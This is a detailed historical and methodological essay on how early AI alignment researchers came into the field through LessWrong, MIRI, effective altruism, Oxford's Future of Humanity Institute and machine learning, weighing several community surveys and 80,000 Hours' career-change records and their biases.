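# How early AI alignment researchers entered the field: community and academic routes

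## The three routes and what counts as entering the field

AI alignment research is technical or conceptual work on making advanced AI systems pursue what people intend, done at least partly out of worry about very capable AI. In 2000 almost nobody did this. By 2019 perhaps fifty people did it full-time, at a non-profit in Berkeley, a few universities and a few technology companies. Accounts differ on how they entered the field. Some credit the online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, some credit a philosophy institute at Oxford and its director's book, and others credit machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

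### The institutions, 2000 to 2016

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. They intended to build a "Friendly, self-improving" AI themselves. The Institute dropped that mission statement in 2007, but Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, could not determine when its staff had shifted from trying to bring about advanced AI to trying to make it safe. In 2013 it took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

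The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival and other large questions about its future. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there formed the basis of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that opened in 2009 and became the main meeting place of what people now call the rationalist community.

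Recruitment was part of the plan from the start. In an early LessWrong essay, now on Read the Sequences as *Rationality*, Yudkowsky recalled that after years of getting bogged down he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", though he accepted that many of them would not care about his own project. Carl Shulman, then on the Institute's staff, wrote more bluntly in a late 2011 LessWrong thread, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor…*, that Yudkowsky had spent several years on the two sites and a book "in part to recruit a more substantial team". The Institute also recruited more directly, paying from June 2009 for volunteers to visit for between a week and three months. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) repeated the offer.

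80,000 Hours followed in 2011. It gives career advice within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The movement came to count AI risk among its main causes. In 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, on how machine intelligence could surpass human intelligence and escape control.

Machine learning became a substantial route into the field around 2016. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and has described why he began to worry, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which listed research problems in terms machine learning researchers could work with. OpenAI's safety work grew, and Google DeepMind hired most of its first safety group at the end of 2016.

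### How many people there were

The best evidence for the size of the field around 2010 is close to a staff list. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed the Singularity Institute, and his notes list seven people with research or outreach tasks (Karnofsky 2011). One was planning a panel of experts on subjects like nutrition, and Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Shulman said later that year that Yudkowsky and, to a lesser extent, the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff had done a disproportionate share of the technical work. Even with Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford included, a dozen people would be a generous estimate, and a strict definition of "alignment research" might leave two or three.

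The figures for 2015 show how rough such estimates are. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 50 full-time technical researchers for that year. A reader who had been around at the time would have guessed 30 at most, which is the better estimate, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. The estimate is too high because the model counts each organisation's present staff in every year since its founding, so DeepMind's 30 safety researchers of 2025 are counted from 2010 onwards.

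A count made closer to the time is consistent with this. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), FHI and MIRI did nearly all the work in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain (Google's other AI laboratory) had about one each. That makes ten to fifteen people at the four best-known employers, though the company figures rest on hearsay about hiring. A figure for 2019 has to be interpolated between the roughly 30 technical researchers that Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated for 2017 and the roughly 50 that Vox reported for 2020. For comparison, the 2025 analysis arrives at roughly 600.

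Percentages are unstable with numbers this small. In a field of thirty, counting five more people as coming from LessWrong raises its share by seventeen percentage points. The selection of who gets counted is also biased. The 2017 count included self-described AI safety projects and projects that people in the field had pointed out, but excluded anyone working on verification, control or transparency for other reasons. This rule is reasonable because those people were mostly not worried about superintelligence, but it tends to find researchers who were in touch with the community and miss a professor who came to the same worry alone and never called the work AI safety.

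### Three answers

The case for LessWrong and the Singularity Institute is that they built up a supply of potential researchers when nobody else was hiring. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that it had taken twelve years of movement-building to create, among other things, "a pool of potential researchers". He thought the pool was now big enough for the Institute to hire qualified people if it had the money. A month earlier, four people had spent a week at its offices working on the mathematics of Friendly AI: Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Mihály Barasz, who worked at Google, and Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. When AI companies started hiring, they recruited several key researchers from MIRI and FHI. If this account is right, part of what looks like machine learning's own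 contribution after 2016 came from people whom the older institutions had already persuaded or trained.

The 2011 thread contains some evidence against this. A questioner, apparently the cryptographer Wei Dai, observed that years of blogging had not brought the Institute a single full-time researcher on Friendly AI. Shulman did not dispute the point, but replied that growing numbers of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, some of them already in AI PhD programmes, and that there had been no real team for them to join. Both could be right, because a blog that reaches students will show few results until they finish their degrees, and by then other employers may want them.

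People who credit Oxford and the book mostly mean that they made concern about superintelligence respectable. In 2010, a graduate student with that concern could show her supervisor some blog posts and a handful of papers; five years later she could also show him a widely reviewed book by an Oxford professor. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* credited Bostrom with bringing order to ideas that might never have survived outside "the half-crazy Internet". Burden et al. date the modern era of the field from shortly after the book, and call the attention to it and to the boom in deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) "a rallying cry for research talent and funding". In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Bostrom argued for expanding the field at once, partly to have "top minds" in place before the problem took clearer shape.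 He thought it needed mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and maybe philosophers. In a later interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he considered the problem to be taken seriously already and recruitment to be the next task.

Deep learning took off in 2012, Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and money and people arrived soon after both, so timing alone cannot separate the effects of deep learning and the book. Burden et al. write only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth. The book also had ties to the community. Bostrom came out of transhumanism, a movement that expected technology to transform the human condition, and the early Singularity Institute was surrounded by the same movement. According to a transcript that MIRI (2014) released, Muehlhauser was already setting up a reading group on the near-final draft in October 2013 for people from MIRI's workshops.

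On the machine learning account, researchers did not need advocates to bring them to the subject. Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky had worried about losing control of machines, as Adam Gleave of FAR.AI noted in his talk *AGI Safety*. Norbert Wiener described the danger of giving a powerful machine the wrong objective in 1960, and Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe cited him for it in 2016. But researchers lacked a system that misbehaved in ways serious and interesting enough to study. Gleave dates the change to 2016, when the theoretical problems began to turn concrete, leading developers started safety teams, and academic interest grew. By then an engineer could come to the concern through her own work. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student in computer science, had outlined that path in a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) wrote up. His argument,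 which does not involve superintelligence, is that poorly engineered systems do harm and people rely on autonomous systems more and more, so someone has to work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors.

Steinhardt's case is not straightforward evidence for this view, however. In its summary of an October 2013 strategy meeting, MIRI (2014) introduced him and Dario Amodei as members of the effective altruism community. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Two early advocates of the machine learning framing were therefore already in the movement, but this does not tell us whether either of them joined it before or after he began to worry about AI.

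### Four stages of entry

Much of this disagreement goes away once "entering the field" is divided into four stages. First exposure is when a person meets the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous. Conviction is when they come to believe it matters enough to act on. Training is when they learn the skills the work requires. The first position is the first job, grant or studentship in which they do alignment research.

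Marta is an invented researcher. In 2010, as a mathematics undergraduate, she reads *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's serial fan fiction, and follows a link to LessWrong. She likes the essays on probability but finds the ones on AI far-fetched. In 2014 she begins a PhD in machine learning under a supervisor with no interest in AI risk. That winter she reads *Superintelligence* and disputes its arguments for a month before being persuaded. She finishes a thesis on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), and in 2018 the head of a company's safety team hears her speak at a conference and hires her.

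Marta first heard of the problem through LessWrong, changed her mind about it through Oxford, and got her skills and her job through machine learning. On a questionnaire that allows one answer, she could honestly give any of the three, though her curriculum vitae would show only the PhD and the company. None of these answers shows what would have happened otherwise. Without the fan fiction, she might well have picked up Bostrom's book anyway, as plenty of people did in 2014, or she might have passed it over as science fiction because nothing had prepared her for it.

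The routes are distinguished by where a person's interest in AI risk came from. On a community route, it came from LessWrong, the Singularity Institute, effective altruism or one of their programmes. On an academic route, it came from university study, academic work or the practice of machine learning. A person can take different routes at different stages, as Marta did. Bostrom's book does not fit neatly under either route, because he was a university philosopher writing about ideas that he and Yudkowsky's circle had been developing for a decade.

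The stages need not come in Marta's order either. Barasz had a master's degree in mathematics and a job at Google when the Singularity Institute made him a research associate in 2012. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, the Institute's plan from the same year, proposed roughly this path. The Institute would find people who already had the mathematical ability, which seemed the hardest thing to teach, then train them in AI risk and rationality, and keep the few who became deeply committed. So even the organisation most associated with the community route expected people to get most of their technical training at universities.

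### Why organisers cared about the answer

The Singularity Institute had about $500,000 a year to spend in early 2011, and its staff listed two ways of winning people over: publishing, to gain prestige among academics, and "evangelism", to interest more people and prepare for a future research team. Karnofsky pressed them towards publishing. He accepted many of their premises, but he wanted to see publications, patents or products before he would believe they had the right people. By December Muehlhauser was leaning away from academic publishing. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* he said mainstream journals were probably a poor use of the Institute's effort, partly because more people read Yudkowsky's posts and Bostrom's online drafts than read the journals.

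Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had this argument with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei at a meeting in October 2013. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI was engaging the right community. Yudkowsky replied that he was gathering people to do research more than people to influence others. Muehlhauser said that technical work attracted stronger thinkers than strategy did, and that academics were more receptive to it. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

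The main disagreement was over how to get academics working on the problem. Karnofsky thought their main fault was not choosing problems by importance, and that many would do good work if someone could get them started anyway. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, since academics know how to turn a vague problem into a formal one. Yudkowsky called that a miracle he would treasure but not rely on. He expected that MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before it could hand it to anyone else. These predictions about recruitment implied very different budgets. If Steinhardt and Amodei were right, a clear paper in the right vocabulary could bring in more researchers than years of community-building, and Amodei tried something close to this in 2016 when he co-wrote "Concrete Problems". Yudkowsky's view favored funding a small team that already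 understood the problem.

MIRI moved somewhat closer to the academics. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director in 2015, expected "more engagement with the academic mainstream" to be the biggest change under him. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, and it later surveyed people working on such risks about what had drawn them to the work.

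## What community surveys found

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 217 people how they had come to work, or plan to work, on threats to humanity's long-term future. Two of its grantmakers wanted to know which organisations, writings and events had brought people in, to decide what to fund. They called the field "longtermist priority work", after longtermism, the view that how the distant future goes matters a great deal for what people should do now. In practice this meant reducing risks from advanced AI, preventing catastrophic pandemics, and getting more people to do such work.

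Only some of the respondents were alignment researchers, but the survey is the most informative one on how people entered alignment research in the late 2010s, because the larger surveys of the period asked about effective altruism in general.

### The people Open Philanthropy invited

The survey was by invitation only. The grantmakers asked well-connected people in technical AI safety, biosecurity and several other areas to recommend people they would be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping. These advisers also had to value each nominee's future work enough that they would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the nominee in the field.

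Nominees also had to be fairly new, and the advisers' opinion of their careers had to have risen substantially since mid-2017. They had to know effective altruism, or someone in it, well enough not to find a long, personal questionnaire strange. The grantmakers wrote to 242 people, and 217 answered. Each respondent got $200, for themselves or a charity, and probably spent about three hours on the questionnaire.

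The survey asked for people whose reputations had risen recently, which excluded most of those who were well known by 2016. Paul Christiano, who was working with Yudkowsky in 2012, would probably not have qualified. The survey is therefore weak evidence about people in the field around 2010 and better evidence about those who joined later.

Asking advisers to nominate people with ties to effective altruism causes a worse problem. Suppose forty people start alignment research in 2018. Twenty come through LessWrong or effective altruism, and twenty come through machine learning laboratories and know nobody in either community. Advisers following these rules would nominate only people from the first twenty, and a survey of those nominees would find that everyone had come by the community route. The response rate of nearly 90% does not correct this bias, which arises when people are nominated,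 before anyone answers. The survey can therefore show which parts of the community mattered to people who had some connection to it, but not what share of alignment researchers came through it.

It is hard to tell how many of the 217 did technical AI work. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021), one of the two grantmakers, sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for in the medium term. Technical AI work was one of at least ten groups. Others were AI policy, general policy, community building, global priorities research, and a large group whose plans were unclear, partly because many respondents were young. About 15% had clear interests in more than one area, so Rose had to judge where to put them.

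If about fifty people did technical alignment research full-time in 2020, they could have made up at most about 23% of the sample. The group for technical AI work could have been somewhat larger, because it also included students who only intended to do the work. Either way, most respondents were probably doing something else. The published rankings pool all respondents, so a biosecurity researcher influenced by a book on charity counts as much as an alignment researcher influenced by Yudkowsky.

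Respondents' education looks much more like an academic route, whatever first interested them in the long-term future. Rose reports that 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and that 68% had studied a science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. Sixty-one per cent had attended one of fifteen top-ranked universities.

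### How the scoring worked

The questionnaire opened by asking for the respondent's "origin story" in a paragraph or two. Respondents then listed anything since the start of their teens that had raised their expected good effect on the world above that of people with similar abilities and upbringing, and picked the four most important items. The instructions were to leave out things like going to university if most of their peers had done the same. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what is distinctive about these people, but a computer scientist who learned machine learning in an ordinary degree course might well have left the course out, so the answers understate what universities contributed.

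Respondents then saw a table of 34 "influences", which were organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places from effective altruism or neighbouring communities like LessWrong. For each one, they could tick that it had slightly helped them to have a positive impact (1 point), helped (3 points) or helped a lot (10 points), or that it had hindered them to the same degrees (−1, −3 or −10 points). A neutral effect scored 0.

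People could tick several boxes for the same influence, and the grantmakers averaged their points. Someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for LessWrong would have given it (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. To get an influence's final score, the grantmakers added up its points from all respondents and divided by the total for all influences.

The point values of 1, 3 and 10 are arbitrary, and they affect the results. One employee whose employer helped her a lot counts for more than nine readers whom a blog helped slightly. Respondents could give the top rating only three times, so anyone with five decisive influences had to mark two of them down from ten points to three.

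The grantmakers also calculated a weighted version of each score. They and a group of advisers gave every respondent a weight based on a guess at how much good that person's career would do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted for as much as one person with a weight of 100. Most weights were below 100 and a few were far above it, so a handful of people could move the weighted results. Open Philanthropy preferred the weighted version because it wanted to know what had helped the most valuable careers. The unweighted version is better for studying how people entered a field, because each person enters once, however valuable their career turns out to be, and people who had been doing the work for longer tended to get higher weights.

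### First contact

Half the respondents had encountered effective altruism or related ideas by age 20, and 27% had by age 18. The related ideas included the rationality that Yudkowsky wrote about, Bostrom's work on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential), and occasionally the futurism of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The median year of first encounter was 2015, but this is approximate because it was calculated by subtracting one age from another.

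A median of 2015 means that about half of these people first heard of the ideas after *Superintelligence* was published. By then the Oxford and LessWrong routes were no longer very separate. Blogs discussed the book, effective altruism groups recommended it, and a student could come across the ideas of both Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the same week.

The most common way into the field was through other people, who had some part in 79 of the 217 first contacts (36%). In about a quarter of all cases, a friend, partner or relative played a central role rather than just passing on a link. A friend who mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to someone who then read all of it and spent months on LessWrong did not count as central, and the fan fiction was credited instead.

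Respondents named no one more than twice as the person who had introduced them to the ideas. Any influence Yudkowsky or Bostrom had on recruitment came mostly through people who read their work and then talked to their friends.

About 4% of respondents, or eight or nine people, first encountered the ideas in a class, nearly always at university. All but one of these classes were in philosophy, and the other was in computer science. Machine learning was therefore a very minor source of first exposure among respondents, though the sample would have missed people who became concerned about AI in a laboratory and never joined the community.

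Fewer people named Bostrom's work as their first contact than named a class, yet his writings were among the most important influences overall. Perhaps *Superintelligence* did more to convince people than to introduce them to the subject, as it did for the invented Marta. A few respondents also first met his ideas second-hand, through a long post on the blog Wait But Why that drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil.

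Thirteen of the 217 had come across two clusters of ideas separately before learning that they were connected. Often the two were LessWrong-style rationality and effective altruism, or Bostrom and effective altruism. Nobody asked them about this, so thirteen is a minimum, and the true number is probably much higher. If someone had already found Bostrom on her own when a friend took her to an effective altruism meeting, she would probably have heard about AI risk even without one of the two, but missing one might have changed whether she did anything about it.

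### What respondents gave credit to

Rose compared several measures of influence because each has faults. Besides the points, these included how often people named something among their top four factors before seeing the list, how often they mentioned it at all, and how often they put it among their top three from the list. Seven influences did well on most of these measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, effective altruism groups in cities and universities, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer.

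OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs reasoning workshops, formed a second tier. They matched or beat the first seven on some measures and did worse on others.

The exact order depends on the measure. Before respondents saw the list, they named effective altruism groups among their top four factors far more often than any other item on it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, CFAR and FHI came third, fourth and fifth in the unweighted version of that ranking, but fewer than sixteen people named each of these three, so two or three different answers could have changed their order.

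The results offer support for crediting either the Singularity Institute's circle or Oxford, but the survey entries do not correspond neatly to the routes. Respondents had to rate Yudkowsky's writings separately from LessWrong, and Bostrom's writings separately from FHI, so no single score measures what either group did as a whole. Adding the scores together would not show which route mattered more, because many people gave points to both.

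MIRI was on the list but appears in neither tier. When respondents named the AI safety workshops and summer programmes that MIRI ran with CFAR as a top influence, the grantmakers split the credit evenly between the two organisations. Still, Yudkowsky's essays and fiction seem to have mattered to more of these people than MIRI, which he co-founded. This fits Shulman's account of the writing as partly a recruiting effort, although many of the recruits ended up working elsewhere.

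OpenAI is the only one of the ten entries that clearly belongs to the machine learning industry, and it scored well mainly because it employed some of the respondents. These employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. OpenAI did considerably worse in the unweighted figures. A job there may have little to do with how someone came to care about AI risk. FHI also employed people in the sample, which may explain some of its score.

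The best-scoring influences had about forty times the points of the worst, and none had more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, the grantmakers had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. When Rose divided the points by type, organisations received 60 to 70%, books and other writings 20 to 30%, and groups and discussion sites 10 to 20%. Only one measure allowed direct contact with particular people to be included. On that measure, people received about 30% and organisations' share fell to about 40%.

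University groups accounted for most of what effective altruism groups achieved. Rose found that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55% of the credit given to groups. A student persuaded by Stanford's group took the community route, but she met effective altruism only because she was at Stanford.

### How much the list itself changed the answers

Respondents named 867 top factors before they saw the list. Only about 38% of these matched an item on the list or a specific person. Another 11% or so were clearly connected to the community but vaguer, such as "conversations with EAs". In all, perhaps half were related to effective altruism or similar communities. The rest included supportive families, medical school and having an open mind.

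Such answers almost disappeared once people saw the list. They could still write in other influences, but write-ins made up only 6% of the top influences named at that stage. The question had also changed, so the list was not the only cause. Even so, the scores are off by a factor of about two if they are quoted as shares of everything that shaped these careers.

Rankings by number of mentions also favour influences that many respondents share. If thirty alignment researchers each owed their start to a different doctoral supervisor, no supervisor would appear in the ranking, while a website that five of them had read could make the top ten. The academic route consists mostly of supervisors, courses and laboratories that few respondents have in common. The community has a few famous institutions, which explains part of its lead in such rankings.

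Open Philanthropy's own score gives some idea of how large these effects can be. Open Philanthropy ranked thirteenth or fifteenth before respondents saw the list of influences, and first or second of all 34 when they rated the list. It funded many of the organisations on the list and some of the respondents, and its staff could see who had written what. Some respondents may have been crediting it for grants to other organisations, and some may have been polite. Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking.

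The same suspicion applies more weakly to the rest of the list, because a funder's grantees have an interest in how other grantees score. Some of the advisers who nominated respondents worked for organisations on the list, and leaders of several of those organisations, including MIRI and FHI, had commented on the survey's design. The result for 80,000 Hours is safer than most because it did well whether or not respondents had seen the list, and effective altruism groups did better when respondents hadn't seen it.

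Even individual respondents' answers were not very consistent. In a sample of fifty, about a fifth named an organisation or work among their top factors but, when given a list, passed over it and chose something they had not mentioned. This is not surprising after three hours of questions about their own past.

### People the community put off

Ten of the 34 influences had links to the rationalist community, and on average respondents disliked these more often than the others. Rose found this pattern both in how respondents felt about an influence and in whether they thought it had hindered them. There were exceptions, and some of the rationalist sources with the most critics still had a high net score. For nearly every influence, negative ratings made up less than a tenth of the points.

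Everyone who answered had stayed in the field, or close enough to it for an adviser to recommend them. The survey would have missed someone who read LessWrong in 2011, strongly disliked it and went into computer vision, or a mathematician who was convinced by Bostrom but left because they could not find a job. Rose acknowledged that the survey is almost entirely about success stories. If partly discouraged people complain more about rationalist sources, fully discouraged people might complain even more, but the survey does not show how many of them there were.

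This also rules out comparing how efficiently the routes worked. If a website with a million readers and a student group with three hundred members each produced ten researchers, they would get the same score. To find out which was better at turning interested people into researchers, one would have to follow everyone who encountered either, including those who left.

The dates also limit the results. Rose thought most of the recorded influences took effect between 2015 and 2018. People LessWrong had reached in 2009 were often too well known by 2017 to count as new, and people a podcast had reached in 2019 were not yet well known enough. The results therefore understate the influence of anything that did most of its recruiting before 2015, such as the Singularity Institute.

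### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a member of its grantmaking staff, gives the number of people who named each influence among their top four without seeing a list. Here are the entries most relevant to the routes into alignment research, out of 329 respondents:

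| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| SERI MATS, a research training programme | 6 | 2% |

University groups and 80,000 Hours were again at or near the top. Yudkowsky had three times as many mentions as Bostrom, nine years after *Superintelligence* came out and thirteen after he began his fan fiction. That ratio doesn't necessarily apply to 2014, because the 2023 answers mostly concern influences from 2020 to 2022, when the book was no longer new and FHI was about two years from closing.

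Selection was looser this time and arguably worse. Some names came from organisations that recruited and trained people, and 60% of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that the funder was supporting. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges that the figures may be unrepresentative for these reasons. It also reports an impression that before 2023 many more people reached AI safety through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety first. If that is right, the 2020 survey was taken when effective altruism was near its peak importance as a route into the field, and its results would not apply to people who entered much earlier or much later.

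### LessWrong's shrinking share

The annual surveys of effective altruists go back further, and in the early ones LessWrong was by far the most common introduction to the movement. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analysed answers from 813 people who considered themselves part of the movement. Of these, 255 (31%) had first heard of it on LessWrong, and 15% through friends. Respondents could also name several things that had got them more involved, and LessWrong led again with 316 mentions, followed by GiveWell with 267.

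The volunteers who ran the survey posted it on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, 80,000 Hours or the other large organisations. About 35% of respondents followed a link from LessWrong, more than from anywhere else, and Hurford and colleagues warned that the site was probably over-represented because of where the survey was posted.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* gives an idea of the size of such a bias. A quarter of its respondents had arrived through a link from 80,000 Hours. Excluding them cut the share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours from 12.8% to about 8%. This overcorrects, because people whom 80,000 Hours introduced to effective altruism are more likely to read its newsletter. If LessWrong's 31% shrank in the same proportion, it would be close to 20% and probably still in first place. The real correction might be larger, since a higher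 share of respondents came from LessWrong in 2014 than from 80,000 Hours in 2020.

The next table shows where people first heard of effective altruism. The answer options changed between surveys, so small differences mean little.

| | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 31% | 12% | 9.6% | about 8% |
| Friend or other personal contact | 15% | 16% | 14% | 16.3% |
| 80,000 Hours | 5% | 8% | 9.6% | 12.8% |

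Part of the fall reflects the movement's growth through other sources. LessWrong's count fell from 255 people in 2014 to about 205 in 2019 and about 150 in 2020, while the count for 80,000 Hours rose from 41 to roughly 245 over the whole period. But LessWrong was also much less important to people who had joined recently than to those who had joined early, and by 2018 and 2019 some 17% of new members first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours. Comparing early and late joiners could be misleading, because, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, early members from different sources may have dropped out at different rates.

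Rethink Priorities asked separately what had been important for getting involved. About half of respondents chose 80,000 Hours, four times the share who had first heard of the movement there. About 35% chose personal contacts, and a similar share chose GiveWell. Rethink Priorities also asked what had most helped people to do good. The most common answers were personal contacts (38.7%) and the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%). LessWrong mattered to a significantly smaller share of women and non-binary respondents than of men.

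The 2014 data already showed a difference between hearing of effective altruism and being persuaded by it. GiveWell was the first source for only 39 people, but 267 said it had got them more involved. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories*, a January 2015 post by someone who had worked with the survey data, notes that the question about first hearing was about the term "effective altruism", and that most members the author had talked to held the ideas before they knew the name. The author suspected that most of LessWrong's readers also shared the site's outlook before they arrived. If so, LessWrong attracted like-minded people more than it changed minds, and some of its 255 respondents might have joined the movement without it.

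The same could be true of AI risk. A programmer who had worried about intelligent machines since reading Kurzweil as a teenager would still have ticked "LessWrong" if she first heard of effective altruism there, and the survey would not have recorded where her worry began.

None of these findings is directly about alignment research. In 2014, 332 of the 813 effective altruists supported work on AI risk as a cause, and those who came from LessWrong were more likely than others to support work on existential risk. But supporting a cause usually meant giving money or agreeing with it. More respondents planned to earn money to donate (214) than planned a career in research on any subject, including academic posts (166). The survey is best read as describing the people the field could recruit. A large share of them came from LessWrong in 2014, and a much smaller share did by 2020.

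LessWrong's 2013 survey of its readers found 468 effective altruists, according to Hurford and colleagues. Benjamin Todd estimated that the whole movement had between one and two thousand people at about that time, so between a quarter and a half of all effective altruists may have been LessWrong readers. For 2013, it therefore makes little sense to ask whether a given person came through LessWrong or through effective altruism, since the answer would very often be both. The survey figure does not show how many of the 468 went on to careers in AI.

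### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

By 2024 there were enough alignment researchers to survey them separately. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, collected answers from about 125 of them for AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. Nearly all respondents found the questionnaire on LessWrong. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, FHI, Redwood Research and about twenty other places, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

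The questionnaire covered demographics, personality, moral values, and opinions about alignment research, including what respondents thought their colleagues believed. It also asked about their role and involvement in the alignment community, but it was not designed to find out what had first interested them in the subject or who had persuaded them. The respondents read LessWrong in 2024, but that does not show that they entered the field through it. Someone who moved from a machine learning laboratory in 2022 could easily have started reading it afterwards, because much of the field's discussion takes place there.

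One LessWrong user who gave up halfway through the questionnaire suspected that the sample leaned towards junior people with time to spare. The survey's organisers replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers were funded and about 75% had been doing alignment research for more than a year. Both can be right, since someone eighteen months into a funded first position is still fairly junior.

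The sample is in any case too young to be a good guide to how people entered the field before 2019. Berg and colleagues report that only about 40% of respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and that most were under 30. A 29-year-old respondent would have been about 14 when LessWrong opened and about 19 when *Superintelligence* was published.

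## What career advisers and training programmes recorded

80,000 Hours began recording career changes soon after they happened, whereas surveys ask people to remember how they entered a field, often years later. *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports that the organisation had collected 107 cases by December 2013, and it kept counting for the rest of the decade. It did this to find out whether its advice justified the cost and to show donors the answer, so these are the organisation's estimates of its own effect.

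### How 80,000 Hours counted a career change

80,000 Hours recorded a "significant plan change" when someone reported changing their career plans because of its work and expecting to do more good as a result. Staff got these reports from online surveys and from people they had advised. *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) used a survey that ran from November 2014 to early March 2015, with a $200 prize for one randomly chosen respondent. Of the 218 people who answered, 85 said 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their plans significantly. Staff removed 13 of these because they had counted them the year before.

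We can infer little about readers in general from the 39% of respondents who said yes, because people a website has helped are more likely to fill in its survey. In 2017, 6,680 people filled in the impact survey, about 0.43% of the site's traffic.

Staff then rated each change. By the end of 2018 the ratings were 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and 80,000 Hours meant each level to be worth about ten times the one below. A typical 1 went to someone who pledged to give part of their income to charity. Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety usually earned a 10, and becoming an AI strategy researcher at FHI or OpenAI could earn a 100. Staff had given only one 1,000. When someone had started AI safety research, staff would ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess the person's potential.

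The rating also depended on how likely the change was to happen anyway. A brilliant student already heading for alignment research could get a lower rating than a less promising one who had been about to become a lawyer. This makes sense for measuring the value of advice, but it means the number of 10s is not the number of people who entered a field. A 10 also often marked the start of training, several years before a first position.

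80,000 Hours (2019) described two corrections to its estimates of how much it had affected a person's career. Staff estimated the chance that the person would have made the same change without 80,000 Hours, and the chance that the person would have reached an equally good job later. Together these corrections could reduce the estimated effect by 20% or less in some cases and by 80% or more in others. Often the remaining effect was that the person made the change sooner. Michael Page, a lawyer who went on to advise OpenAI on policy, estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought forward his move into such work by two years.

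Nobody can check an estimate like Page's. He knows better than anyone what he was planning at the time, but he can't know whom he would have met the following year. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was hard to be confident about any one case, but thought the examples were convincing as a group. That is true if the errors are independent, but more examples do not help if most people overrate the conversation they had just before a big decision.

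### People who moved into AI safety

Across all causes, 80,000 Hours recorded 10 new changes rated 10 in 2015, 16 in 2016, 50 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Technical AI safety was its largest focus in 2017. Its *Annual review December 2017* reported that more than 15 people were at graduate school aiming to do technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours, often at leading laboratories like Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). One had published a safety paper and three more were working on papers of their own.

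Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were roughly 30 full-time technical researchers in the same year. Fifteen is about half that number, but the two figures count different people. Someone who started a doctorate in 2017 would probably still have been a student in 2020. If the estimate of 15 is about right, 80,000 Hours did more to increase the supply of future researchers than to expand the field before 2020.

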